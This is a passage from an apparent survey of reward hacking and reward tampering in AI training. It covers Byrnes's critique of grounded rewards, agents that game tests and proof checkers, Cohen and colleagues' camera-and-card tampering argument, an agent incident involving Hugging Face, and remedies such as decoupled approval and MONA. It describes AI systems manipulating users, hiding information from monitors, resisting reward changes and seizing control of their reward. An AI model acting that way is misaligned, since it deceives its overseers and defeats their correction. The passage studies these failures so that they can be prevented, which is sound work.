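| Test results, such as exam marks or checks on a program | Accepting an answer that only looks right | Tests cover a few cases, and some tests are wrong |
| Formal proof checks | Overlooking a bad step in a long argument | The statement may not say what people meant, or the checker may have a bug |

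In the previous section, a judge who saw only the log rewarded the software-installing assistant for hiding error messages. Suppose that a program instead tries to start the software and gives a reward of 1 if it runs. Installation succeeds half the time, so the assistant earns 0.5 on average whether it hides errors or not, and 0 if it doesn't install. Hiding errors no longer raises its reward, but doesn't lower it either. Switching from not installing to installing with hidden errors raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true return from 0 to −0.5, so the new reward is still hackable.

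We should expect this, because Skalse and colleagues' first theorem doesn't depend on where a reward comes from. It applies to a step counter's reading as much as to a rater's score.

Grounding can still improve a reward in ways that the theorem does not cover. In the earlier bridge example, a moisture sensor in the parcel would remove the ambiguity about whether people wanted the parcel dry or wet. The designer decides once that dry is good, and the reward stays correct on any bridge.

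### Silver and Sutton's proposal

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose training systems on rewards measured in the world rather than on human ratings. They argue that an expert who scores a proposed treatment before anyone has tried it is guessing at its effects. A system trained on such scores can't learn strategies that the expert underrates, which limits its performance.

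They count some human reports as grounded. If a user says that a cake tasted good, the report describes a consequence of the recipe, whereas an expert's rating of the recipe only predicts one. The plan itself has three premises:

1. Grounded signals are plentiful. Their examples include heart rate, exam results, energy consumption, profit and "likes".
2. A neural network can select and combine these signals to suit a user's goal. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. For "help me learn Spanish", it might be the user's exam results.
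3. Feedback from the user, such as how satisfied they are, can correct the combination when it turns out to be wrong.

In the simplest version, the network gives each signal $x_i$ a weight $w_i$, and the reward is

$$r_w = \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

The system learns a policy that maximises the return under $r_w$, while a slower process adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied with that policy. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. It is attractive because a little human feedback could direct a lot of learning from measurements.

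They argue that the second level also makes the system safer. If a system told to make paperclips began using up the Earth's resources, people would show concern, and the reward would change before the system finished. Silver made the same argument on a podcast from Google DeepMind, where he worked, saying that a system that responds to distress would choose a different combination of signals as soon as its paperclips started upsetting people.

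Silver and Sutton present this as a sketch with "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and accept that systems acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. Both men are now pursuing the wider programme of learning from experience. Silver's new London laboratory aims to build a system that learns without pre-training, according to Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from experience, according to Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

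### Whether any combination of signals is good enough

Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but thinks the plan for steering it would fail. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) gives examples of how a system could maximise each signal. It could raise a step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or raise recorded sleep by drugging the user. If the goal is for the user to speak good Spanish in five years, it could bribe the examiner, or copy itself and gather money around the world in case the money helps.

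With invented scores, the fitness example might look like this:

| Policy | Steps reading | Sleep reading | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Personal coaching | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Paint shaker | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Sedatives | 3 | 10 | −10 |
| Paint shaker and sedatives | 10 | 10 | −11 |

No choice of positive weights makes coaching the best policy, because the last policy has the highest reading on both signals. More complicated combinations don't help much. Rewarding the lower of the two readings makes each trick useless by itself, but the system can still use both. The network could give very high readings a low reward, but then the system could run the shaker more slowly and give a smaller dose, until both readings were 5. Coaching and cheating would then produce identical readings, so every combination of the two signals would reward them equally, and only another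 signal could distinguish them.

Byrnes makes this point about the second premise in general terms. He imagines a space of reward functions with 100 adjustable weights and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every reward function in the space leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever method of choosing among them won't help.

Byrnes doesn't prove that every reward formula has a flaw. He gives examples and offers to find the flaw in any formula that someone writes down. A commenter on his post mentions an important exception: systems such as AlphaZero learned games in which reward hacking was hardly a concern. The rules of chess define checkmate as winning, so a reward for checkmate matches the goal exactly. A formula whose highest-scoring outcome is bad also does no harm in that respect if the system can't reach that outcome. For example, a fitness app that can only send messages can't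 attach a tracker to a shaker to fake exercise, although it could try to persuade the user to do so.

Silver and Sutton have in mind much less restricted systems, which act on the world for months or years and find strategies that people wouldn't think of. The freedom to find such strategies also makes it harder to rule out bad maxima in advance. Byrnes considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This would reduce the incentive to gather money or control the user, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

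### Whether feedback can correct the reward

Users would presumably complain about sedatives, and the third premise is that their complaints would fix the reward. The repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues is a formal version of a related idea, but its regret bound wouldn't apply here. The bound assumes known features, and step and sleep readings can't serve as those features because coaching and careful cheating produce the same readings but have different true values. The user's satisfaction would have to be an additional signal.

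But Byrnes argues that a capable system could also game a reward based on user satisfaction, by threatening or manipulating the user into giving positive feedback. The same applies to rewards based on signs of happiness or distress. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that human feedback could serve as the system's overall reward, and Byrnes replies that this would give the system a direct reason to control the feedback.

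In the two-level version, the incentive is less direct because feedback changes the weights and the system is trained on the weighted signals. If the system's only goal is reward under its current weights, it has a reason to prevent a complaint or make sure that nobody acts on it, because new weights would lead it to make fewer paperclips.

Early feedback might teach a system not to threaten its user, since a weak system that tried would fail and receive a complaint. But it would learn this from threats that failed, and we can't assume that the lesson will survive once the system becomes able to succeed. A chess program, for example, learns early on that losing its queen is bad, and later learns when to sacrifice it.

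Silver's argument about distress also depends on timing. Suppose that some damage doubles every day, people notice it at 1% of the level at which it becomes irreversible, and correcting the reward takes three days. The damage peaks at 8% of that level, and the correction works. If the damage instead doubles every eight hours, it becomes irreversible a little over two days after people notice it, before the correction is complete. Silver and Sutton point out that learning from physical experience takes time, because a drug trial, for example, can't finish overnight. This limits how fast some systems can improve, but not how fast a system can act once it has learned.

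Byrnes accepts that correction works well today. Developers train a system, switch it off if they don't like what it does, change the reward or the environment, and try again. He expects this "usual agent debugging loop" to keep working for quite a while and to produce profitable systems. It would stop working when a system can plan well enough to anticipate being switched off and plan around it. Developers might see warnings before then, such as clumsy attempts at deception, but he thinks the same loop would remove the visible attempts and leave everyone believing they had solved the problem.

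He limits this prediction to future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. Today's language models get much of their behaviour from imitating human text, and he sees this as some evidence that their apparent kindness is real.

One commenter on the post is more hopeful, because reward hacking is also a commercial problem. If their reward led a million automated researchers to write papers that look good but don't work, progress would stall until someone found a lasting solution to reward hacking, and that solution might also make the systems safer.

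Byrnes argues that developers can get useful work without a general solution to reward hacking. An owner could ask a system to earn a billion dollars, wait until the money is in the bank, check how the system earned it, and only then press a reward button. The system would have to learn from rare, delayed rewards, but he thinks any very capable system will be able to. The method would fail once the system could seize the button.

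The commenter also thinks checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it. Byrnes agrees about money but not about AI safety research, where people have disagreed for years and a wrong argument can convince them. Byrnes's view seems right for goals like the billion dollars, where success eventually becomes obvious. For those goals, reward hacking might not slow progress enough to force anyone to solve it. The commenter's case is stronger for tasks whose failures stay hidden for long, because waiting before pressing the button wouldn't help.

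Sutton objects to the worry itself. Byrnes quotes a talk in which Sutton asks why people already fear AIs that don't exist yet, and replies that Silver and Sutton's own paper predicts how future systems will behave by reasoning about their algorithms. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton told a panel in 2023 that people needn't presume that letting AI set its own goals would be catastrophic. He compared such systems to people, who manage to live together with different goals. This comparison doesn't support the third premise, because it is a reason to worry less about steering AI, not a reason to think feedback can steer it.

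### Rewards that depend on internal reasoning

All the signals discussed so far depend on what a system does and what happens in the world. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) calls such rewards "behaviorist" and gives a general reason to distrust them: a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught.

Suppose a lie gains a system 1 point, people catch 5% of lies, and the penalty for each lie they catch is 10. Lying then gains 0.5 points on average. With a penalty of 100 it loses 4, so the system would no longer lie at random. But if it can recognise when nobody could ever check, it can lie only then and gain 1 point each time, however large the penalty. Byrnes expects training to reward such behaviour repeatedly and the system to generalise from small deceptions to much more serious ones.

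He thinks people are different because the brain's reward system responds to thoughts as well as to events. We can feel bad when we believe a friend is suffering, even if we can't see the friend and nobody would know if we didn't care. He suggests building rewards that depend on the system's internal reasoning, using tools that interpret its neural network. A system could then lose reward for planning a deception, even one that would never have been caught.

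Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to design a reward that depends on a system's thoughts. Such rewards are rare in machine learning, though he mentions one existing example, a bonus for curiosity. A reading of a system's thoughts is also a measurement, and training could favour harmful reasoning that the tools used to read them fail to recognise. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues still applies if the state on which the reward depends includes the system's internal state. The advantage would be practical, because a system can't hide a plan from such a reward merely by waiting until nobody is watching.

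### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

Many signals on Silver and Sutton's list, such as exam results and profit, measure things that people want mainly for what they lead to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that even a slight reward for a means can lead to the worst possible policy, although it encourages the system to do what a sensible person would do on the way to the goal.

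One of their hypothetical cases is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion, first briefly and then for longer, until they recover. We can fit this to their theorem with invented numbers. On each day without a patient, there is a 1% chance that one arrives the next day. The patient then does a day of exercises, which are unpleasant and have a true reward of −1. The therapist can either repeat the exercises the next day or complete the treatment. A cure is worth 100, and the therapist then waits for another patient.

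If the therapist always completes the treatment, a full cycle takes 102 days on average: 100 days of waiting, one of exercises and one for the cure. The true reward is $99/102 \approx 0.97$ per day. Now suppose that the proxy is correct except that it gives a day of exercises 2 points instead of −1:

| Policy | Proxy reward per day | True reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the treatment | 1 | 0.97 |
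| Repeat the exercises forever | 2 | −1 |

The policy that maximises the proxy never cures anyone, and no policy has a lower true reward. An error of 3 points is enough to cause this, even though the cure is worth 100, because the therapist can collect the small reward for exercises every day but the reward for a cure only rarely.

The theorem measures the error by mixing the true reward with the value of each state, meaning the future reward that someone can expect from it. In the example, a day of exercises is worth about 97 points more than a day of waiting by this measure, because a cure can follow immediately. The proxy is

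$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V$ is the value and $\beta$ is the degree of confusion between them. The therapist repeats the exercises forever once $\beta$ is above about 2%. The threshold is roughly $\varepsilon + 1/M$, where $\varepsilon$ is the daily chance that a patient arrives and $M$ is the value of a cure. However small a fixed $\beta$ is, a rare and valuable enough cure will make it too large.

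Marklund and colleagues also show how human feedback could produce this error. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting point and consider where each step leads, but the learner assumes they consider only immediate reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so $\beta$ is 1. In the therapist example, this leads to the worst possible policy even if a cure is worth only 1.02.

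Measuring the reward doesn't prevent the same mistake. Marklund and colleagues recall a simulated bicycle that earned reward for getting closer to its destination and learned to circle it forever. In a boat-racing game, an agent earned points for hitting targets and went round in circles hitting the same ones instead of finishing the lap. The simulators recorded the distances and hits correctly. An agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a reward that another system had learned from people, climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there because the reward gave it points for being close to the key.

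Potential shaping, described earlier, avoids this problem because the therapist would collect the bonus for starting the exercises only once, however often it repeated them. Designers could shape grounded rewards this way, but they would still need a reward for the goal itself, which they lack for many of Silver and Sutton's signals.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only this three-state example, and they think real rewards are unlikely to fit their exact formula. They expect similar failures wherever the real goal offers large rewards that a system can't collect often, but the system can easily repeat a step that is useful for reaching that goal and has little value in itself. A provider would probably notice an AI therapist that never cured anyone and correct its reward, as Silver and Sutton suggest. Marklund and colleagues worry that the therapist might then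 find another intermediate step to repeat, and so on.

### Programs that have to pass tests

Developers already use grounded signals on a large scale when they reward coding systems for passing unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Tests are a good defence against code that only looks right. If a program fails on 10% of inputs, the chance that it passes 100 tests with randomly chosen inputs is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. If it fails on 1% of inputs, the chance is 37%, so rarer faults often get through.

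This calculation assumes that nothing about the program depends on which inputs the tests use. A program that stores the expected answers can pass every test and fail on all other inputs. Such a program earns as much reward in training as a correct one and may be much easier to write. Hiding the tests makes the calculation valid again only if they stay hidden, which they didn't in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

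This seems to matter in training too, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found an especially large rise in exploitation in their coding settings. Their result is evidence against the idea that objective checks remove the problem, although it doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of other differences between the coding and non-coding settings.

Tests can also reject correct programs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems taken from real software projects. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark could be much lower, but it is at least 16% even if every other problem is sound.

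If developers trained a system on a similar set of problems, a policy that always wrote correct programs would pass at most 84% of them. A policy that worked out what each test expected, and wrote programs to match even when the test was wrong, could pass them all. The faulty tests would reward the system for guessing what the tests expect instead of following the instructions.

A check that never accepts a wrong answer can still be hackable. Suppose one policy always writes correct programs, but the tests reject half of them. Another policy writes programs that pass 60% of the time and are incorrect otherwise. Switching from the first to the second raises the proxy return from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the share of correct programs from 100% to 60%.

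### Proofs that a computer can check

Proof checking comes closest to a reward with no gap between the proxy and the true reward. Someone writes a mathematical statement in a formal language, the system writes a proof, and a checker verifies that each step follows from the rules of logic. Unlike a set of unit tests, a proof can cover infinitely many cases. If people want a formal proof of exactly that statement and the checker works, the proxy is the true reward, because it is 1 when they get what they want and 0 when they don't.

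Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is good evidence that a grounded reward can support a huge amount of training, but weaker evidence about goals in general, because hardly any goals are defined as exactly as a correct formal proof.

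Even in mathematics, a formal statement may differ from what its author meant. Suppose someone asks for a natural number $n$ other than 5 with $n - 5 = 0$. Ordinary arithmetic has no such number. But in Lean, a widely used proof language, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $3 - 5 = 0$, and the system can answer 3 with a valid proof that the checker correctly accepts.

Software has the same problem. If the formal requirement for a sorting program is only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, since an empty list is never out of order. The requirement must also say that the output contains exactly the items in the input. A careful reader can catch this kind of mistake, and reading a short statement is usually much easier than checking a long proof. But people still have to judge whether the statement is right, so proof checking reduces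 the need for human judgement without eliminating it.

The checker may also have a bug that lets it accept a false proof. Designers try to reduce this risk by keeping the part that makes the final decision small, and they can run a second, independently written checker. Rare bugs matter more in training than they do for a human mathematician. If one in a billion random attempts triggers a bug, a system that makes 100 million attempts has about a 10% chance of finding it. If it does, the false proof earns full reward, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

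A system that chooses which statements to prove can easily collect reward by proving endless trivial theorems. The reward must then depend on how interesting or useful the theorems are, which no proof checker can measure.

For goals outside mathematics, a proof also depends on a description of the world. Engineers might prove that a drone's control program never lets it hit the ground, assuming the wind stays below 40 kilometres an hour. A proof checker can confirm every step, but the drone may still crash in stronger wind.

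## Systems that can influence their own reward

Every reward is computed and delivered by a physical process, and a system that acts in the world may be able to affect that process. Even a proof checker's result reaches the learner as a number in a computer's memory. If the system interferes with the process, the reward it observes can differ from the one its designers intended, even if they chose the reward perfectly.

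A system can influence its own reward at several points. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could replace the program that computes its reward with one that always returns the maximum. They compare this to a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains. If developers train the reward program on human feedback, the agent could influence the feedback instead. It could also give the program false inputs, for example by covering a camera.

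### A model of corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe all these cases with one model. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$, which can differ from state to state, turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads 1. $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and changes nothing in the other rooms. Ordinary reinforcement learning can cope with random noise, because noisy readings average out over many visits, but not with the shower, which gives the same false reading every time.

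Everitt and colleagues add up regret over all the agent's steps. They prove that if any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\text{worst-case regret of } \pi \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \times \text{worst-case regret of the worst policy}.$$

Suppose the robot will divide 100 steps between the kitchen and the shower, and its sensor reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. The readings may be right, or both may be reversed. If the robot spends all its time in the shower, its regret is 0 if the readings are right and 100 if they are reversed. If it stays in the kitchen, these values are swapped. Tossing a coin at each step to choose the room gives an expected regret of 50 in both cases. Any policy's expected regrets in the two cases add up to 100, so no policy can do better than 50 in the worst case.

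The general proof uses the same reversal. For every possible world there is another in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the observed reward stays the same. The agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its true returns in the two worlds add up to the number of steps, so a high return in one means a low return in the other.

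If every kind of corruption is allowed, the observed reward carries no information about the true one. Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising for this reason, and treat it as grounds for specifying exactly how observed and true rewards are related. Assuming only that few states are corrupt doesn't rule out a large loss. Suppose ten rooms have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of these are false. A robot that can move freely tries every room and settles in the one with the observed reward of 1. That room and the one with the observed reward of 0.1 may be the two corrupt ones, with their true rewards swapped. The robot then earns 0.1 at every step when it could have earned 1.

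A robot that treats the readings only as evidence, and maximises the true reward it expects, can fail just as badly. It too ends up preferring some room, and nothing it observes can rule out that this room's reading is false. This is still a worst-case result, so a robot with sensible prior beliefs about corruption could do well on average. (Quantilisers can also be more robust, if states with high rewards far outnumber corrupt ones.)

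### Checking a reading from somewhere else

The robot can learn the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, so it has no other evidence to check the reading against. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if an agent in one state can also learn about the rewards of other states. For example, the agent might watch an expert choose where to go or receive a careful human evaluation of an earlier situation.

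Suppose the true rewards are 0.8 in the kitchen, 0.5 in the study and 0.1 in the shower, and only the shower is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the robot collects these readings:

| Where the robot is | Reading for kitchen | Reading for study | Reading for shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Study | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary learner sees only each room's reading of its own reward, and these readings are 0.8, 0.5 and 1. The shower, which reads 1, is a reasonable choice even given that at most one room is corrupt. The learner could lose at most 0.8 per step by staying there, if the shower is really worth 0. It could lose 1 per step by staying in the kitchen, if the kitchen is really worth 0 and the shower's reading is right. With the full table, the robot can take a majority vote. Two other rooms give the shower a reward of 0.1, and at most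 one room can be wrong, so the robot goes to the kitchen.

The general theorem assumes that at most $q$ states are corrupt. If the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state it knows to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, it can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time, and its average regret per step then falls towards zero. The bound on that time can be enormous, because the agent in the proof explores at random until it has seen everything. The bound is 972 steps with three rooms and three actions, and about $4 \times 10^{27}$ steps with 100 states, 10 actions and journeys of up to 10 steps.

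The theorem also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other. If the shower permanently destroyed the sensor, the robot could make no more comparisons. More seriously, the theorem requires the corruption to depend on where the agent is. If the supervisor wrongly believes that the shower is a good place for a robot, every room will give the same false reading and the vote will be wrong. Everitt and colleagues accept that their assumption suits faulty sensors better than mistaken or irrational people.

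### The box and the camera

A capable agent might also work out for itself how its reward is delivered. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that it would then try to take control of that delivery. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the display and sends the number to the agent as its reward. If the box is always right, only the delivery of the reward can go wrong.

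Everything the agent has seen is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test these hypotheses by holding a card marked 1 in front of the camera. Its reward jumps to 1 because the reward comes from what the camera sees. The best plan for collecting reward is then to keep the card in place and stop anyone from removing it. More energy or protection always makes an interruption slightly less likely, so the agent always has a reason to acquire more. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

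The argument is informal and depends on several premises, each of which someone could deny.

The agent must form hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does to think of the camera hypothesis. Sutton's complaint about people who fear AIs that don't exist yet applies most strongly to this premise, although GPT-5.6 Sol could already exploit the way METR scored it. If the premise is false, the agent won't plan to tamper with its reward, but it may still learn to by trial and error.

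The agent must also plan rationally to get future reward, and it must value information that helps it do so. Researchers who doubt that training produces a system that wants reward reject this premise, and Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses that doubt. A system that only imitates people also doesn't fit the premise, since it might understand exactly how the camera works and have no interest in the card.

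Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent has no strong built-in bias towards the box hypothesis. To see how strong a bias would stop the agent from running the test, suppose that the box reads 0.6, the agent loses one minute's reward by trying the card, and it plans a million minutes ahead. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can use the card to gain an extra 0.4 a minute from then on. An agent that gives this hypothesis a probability of 1% expects to gain about 4,000 points from the test and lose only 0.6. It would skip the test only if it put the probability below about 1 in 670,000.

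Assistance games are meant to provide such a bias by having the robot treat the human's actions only as evidence of the reward. If that works, the robot never seriously considers the card. But it still has to identify the human's actions in its sensor data, and it may be unable to distinguish a nod from a convincing picture of one, which raises the same problem again.

The agent must also lose little by running the test, whichever hypothesis is true. Risk aversion, one of the remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss, could make the test too risky for the agent if it predicted that people might catch it and switch it off. An agent that never ran the test would still have a reason to improve the world, because doing so raises both the number on the box and the number that the camera sees.

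An agent can take control of its reward only if its available actions include some way to do so. One that can't reach the camera that records its reward, for example, has to earn that reward by improving the world. Cohen and colleagues think that an agent that can do enough different things probably has a way to take control. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* says that simple systems with restricted actions don't, but that internet access would open up many more possibilities.

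Finally, the agent must be able to defeat people who try to stop it, whereas Silver and Sutton's plan depends on users being able to correct the reward in time. If people can always stop the agent, tampering is a harmful but fixable problem, and the conclusion about energy and food doesn't follow.

Each premise is only a claim about what is likely, so the conclusion is less certain than any of them. If there are six independent premises and each is 80% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 26%. That is far from proof, but it would still be a high probability for an outcome this bad. The claim about ambiguity is much more certain, because the camera hypothesis correctly describes where the reward comes from and so no observation can refute it.

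In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked.

The incident shows that existing systems can go far outside their task to learn about the process that scores them. This supports the premises about forming hypotheses and having enough possible actions. It doesn't show that the agents wanted reward, or that they would have taken control of it if they could. Learning how a scorer works helps with tampering, but it also helps with doing well on a test. The agents may also have been acting on a habit that training reinforced. METR has since called for independent investigators to check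 whether such misbehaviour originated in particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Feedback on actions that the system didn't take

An agent has a reason to tamper if tampering raises the score of the tampering action. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) break this link by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. The supervisor rates how good the action would be in the long run, so the agent learns to choose the action with the highest approval now, without adding up future rewards.

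Suppose an agent can work, which deserves an approval of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any feedback. Under ordinary training, pressing the button scores 10 and working scores 1. Now suppose the agent presses the button with probability $p$ but asks for feedback on a separately chosen action. The average feedback is $1 + 10p$ for work and $10p$ for the button. Work always scores 1 more, so training favours it however often the agent presses the button.

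Uesato and colleagues prove that, on average, each training update is the same as it would be without corruption. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action, which they think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. If pressing the button instead makes the supervisor approve of button-pressing, it might add 10 only to answers about the button. Those answers then average $10p$, where $p$ is the fraction of the time the agent presses the button, while answers about work stay at 1. An agent that starts out pressing the button less than 10% of the time learns to work, but one that starts above 10% learns to press it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still work if such actions are rare enough at the start.

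They tested it in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could change its score by moving a block. These are the results for their agents based on Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
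| Ordinary training with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of a separate action | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary training with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval. Agents that learned from approval tampered when they happened to pass a block, but didn't seek blocks out. Decoupling then roughly halved the remaining tampering. With another training method, decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as the agent that had no reason to touch the blocks because its reward was secure.

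The penalty did not prevent tampering. The detector had caught almost every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but the agent trained against it learned to go back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

The approval in these experiments came from a network that had already learned the task with a secure reward, so the supervisor was nearly ideal. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that nobody had carried out. Decoupling protects the supervisor's judgments from tampering, but they can still be wrong.

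### Judging plans by the current reward function

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose a design in which a planning agent predicts each plan's outcome and scores that prediction with its current reward function. They call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function.

Suppose a robot earns 5 points a day for tidying and plans for ten days. It could instead spend the first day rewriting its reward function so that it earns 10 points a day whatever it does. An agent that maximises the points it will receive rewrites the function, because that earns 90 points instead of 50. An agent that scores plans with its current reward function predicts that it would have no reason to tidy after the rewrite. Nine days of idleness score 0 under the current function, so this agent leaves it alone.

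This removes only the reason to change the reward function. If the function counts clear patches of floor in a camera image, a plan to hold a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera still scores well. The designers also have to give the agent a function it can apply to predicted events. If the agent has to learn that function from past rewards, the ambiguity between the box and the camera returns, because "the number the camera sees" fits the data perfectly.

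The design can also make an agent resist legitimate changes. Suppose the designers plan to switch the robot from tidying to cooking after five days. By its current function, accepting the change is worth 25 points, while spending a day preventing it and then tidying for nine days is worth 45. The designers can avoid this by making the robot plan as if it will always follow today's function, whatever happens to the program. It then expects 50 points if it leaves the program alone and 45 if it spends a day on either tampering or resisting, so it does neither. But because it wrongly predicts that it will keep tidying, it will not prepare for cooking.

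### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Covering a camera usually pays off later, when the agent collects rewards that the camera would have prevented. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent so that later rewards don't affect what it learns about an earlier step. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent maximises

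$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on.

Suppose covering the camera loses the agent 1 point now and lets it collect 5 undeserved points at the next step. Ordinary training counts both, so it reinforces the plan for its net gain of 4 points. Under MONA, covering the camera scores −1 plus the overseer's approval. If the overseer sees no use in it, the approval is 0 and the agent learns not to do it. This works even if the overseer doesn't notice the trick, as long as the overseer isn't persuaded that covering the camera is a good idea.

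Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a simplified causal diagram, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the immediate reward and the approval, for example by misleading the overseer about what an action will do. So the method addresses reward hacks that need several steps, but not flattery or other hacks that work in a single step.

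They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, but not for tests that covered the problem well. Ordinary training taught it to write trivially simple tests and poor programs that passed them. MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
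- A language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its summary. In the artificial data, an applicant's cash flow gave the right answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.
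- An agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could score with both. The MONA agent pushed one box in, as intended.

All three experiments are small, and the researchers designed each one to have a hack that takes several steps. In the programming experiment, they also told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave it room to improve. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works as the theory predicts, but they don't show how often hacks in realistic training need more than one step. The programming model could also have cheated in a single step, by writing a program that returned the expected answers to its tests.

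The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on the decisions that a fixed copy of the loan model made from each summary. The summaries soon began to pass on nationality again, because summaries that did so led to better decisions and earned more approval. MONA is safer because it doesn't reinforce strategies that the overseer can't see the point of, so it directly conflicts with Silver and Sutton's proposal to reward consequences.

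MONA therefore makes a system worse at long-range planning. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have given it little approval. Like covering the camera, the move looked useless at the time and helped later, and MONA discourages both.

How much the agent loses depends on the overseer. If the approval equals the future reward the best possible policy would collect, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the future reward some expert would collect, MONA does at least as well as the expert, and can do better by improving on the expert's choice at every step. Both results define success as observed reward and require estimates that a human overseer could give only roughly. In the grid world, adding noise to the approval made the fully short-sighted agent less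 reliable. Letting it plan a few steps ahead could restore its performance without bringing back the hack, but the hack returned when it planned further ahead.

Farquhar and colleagues couldn't prove that a shorter planning horizon always means less reward hacking. An agent might take the first step of a hack for some other reason, and then need only one more step to exploit it. They also give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because people can probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm. They expect MONA's loss in performance to become worth accepting when systems find strategies that their overseers can no longer evaluate.

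## How much a reward must say, and how much evaluation can cover

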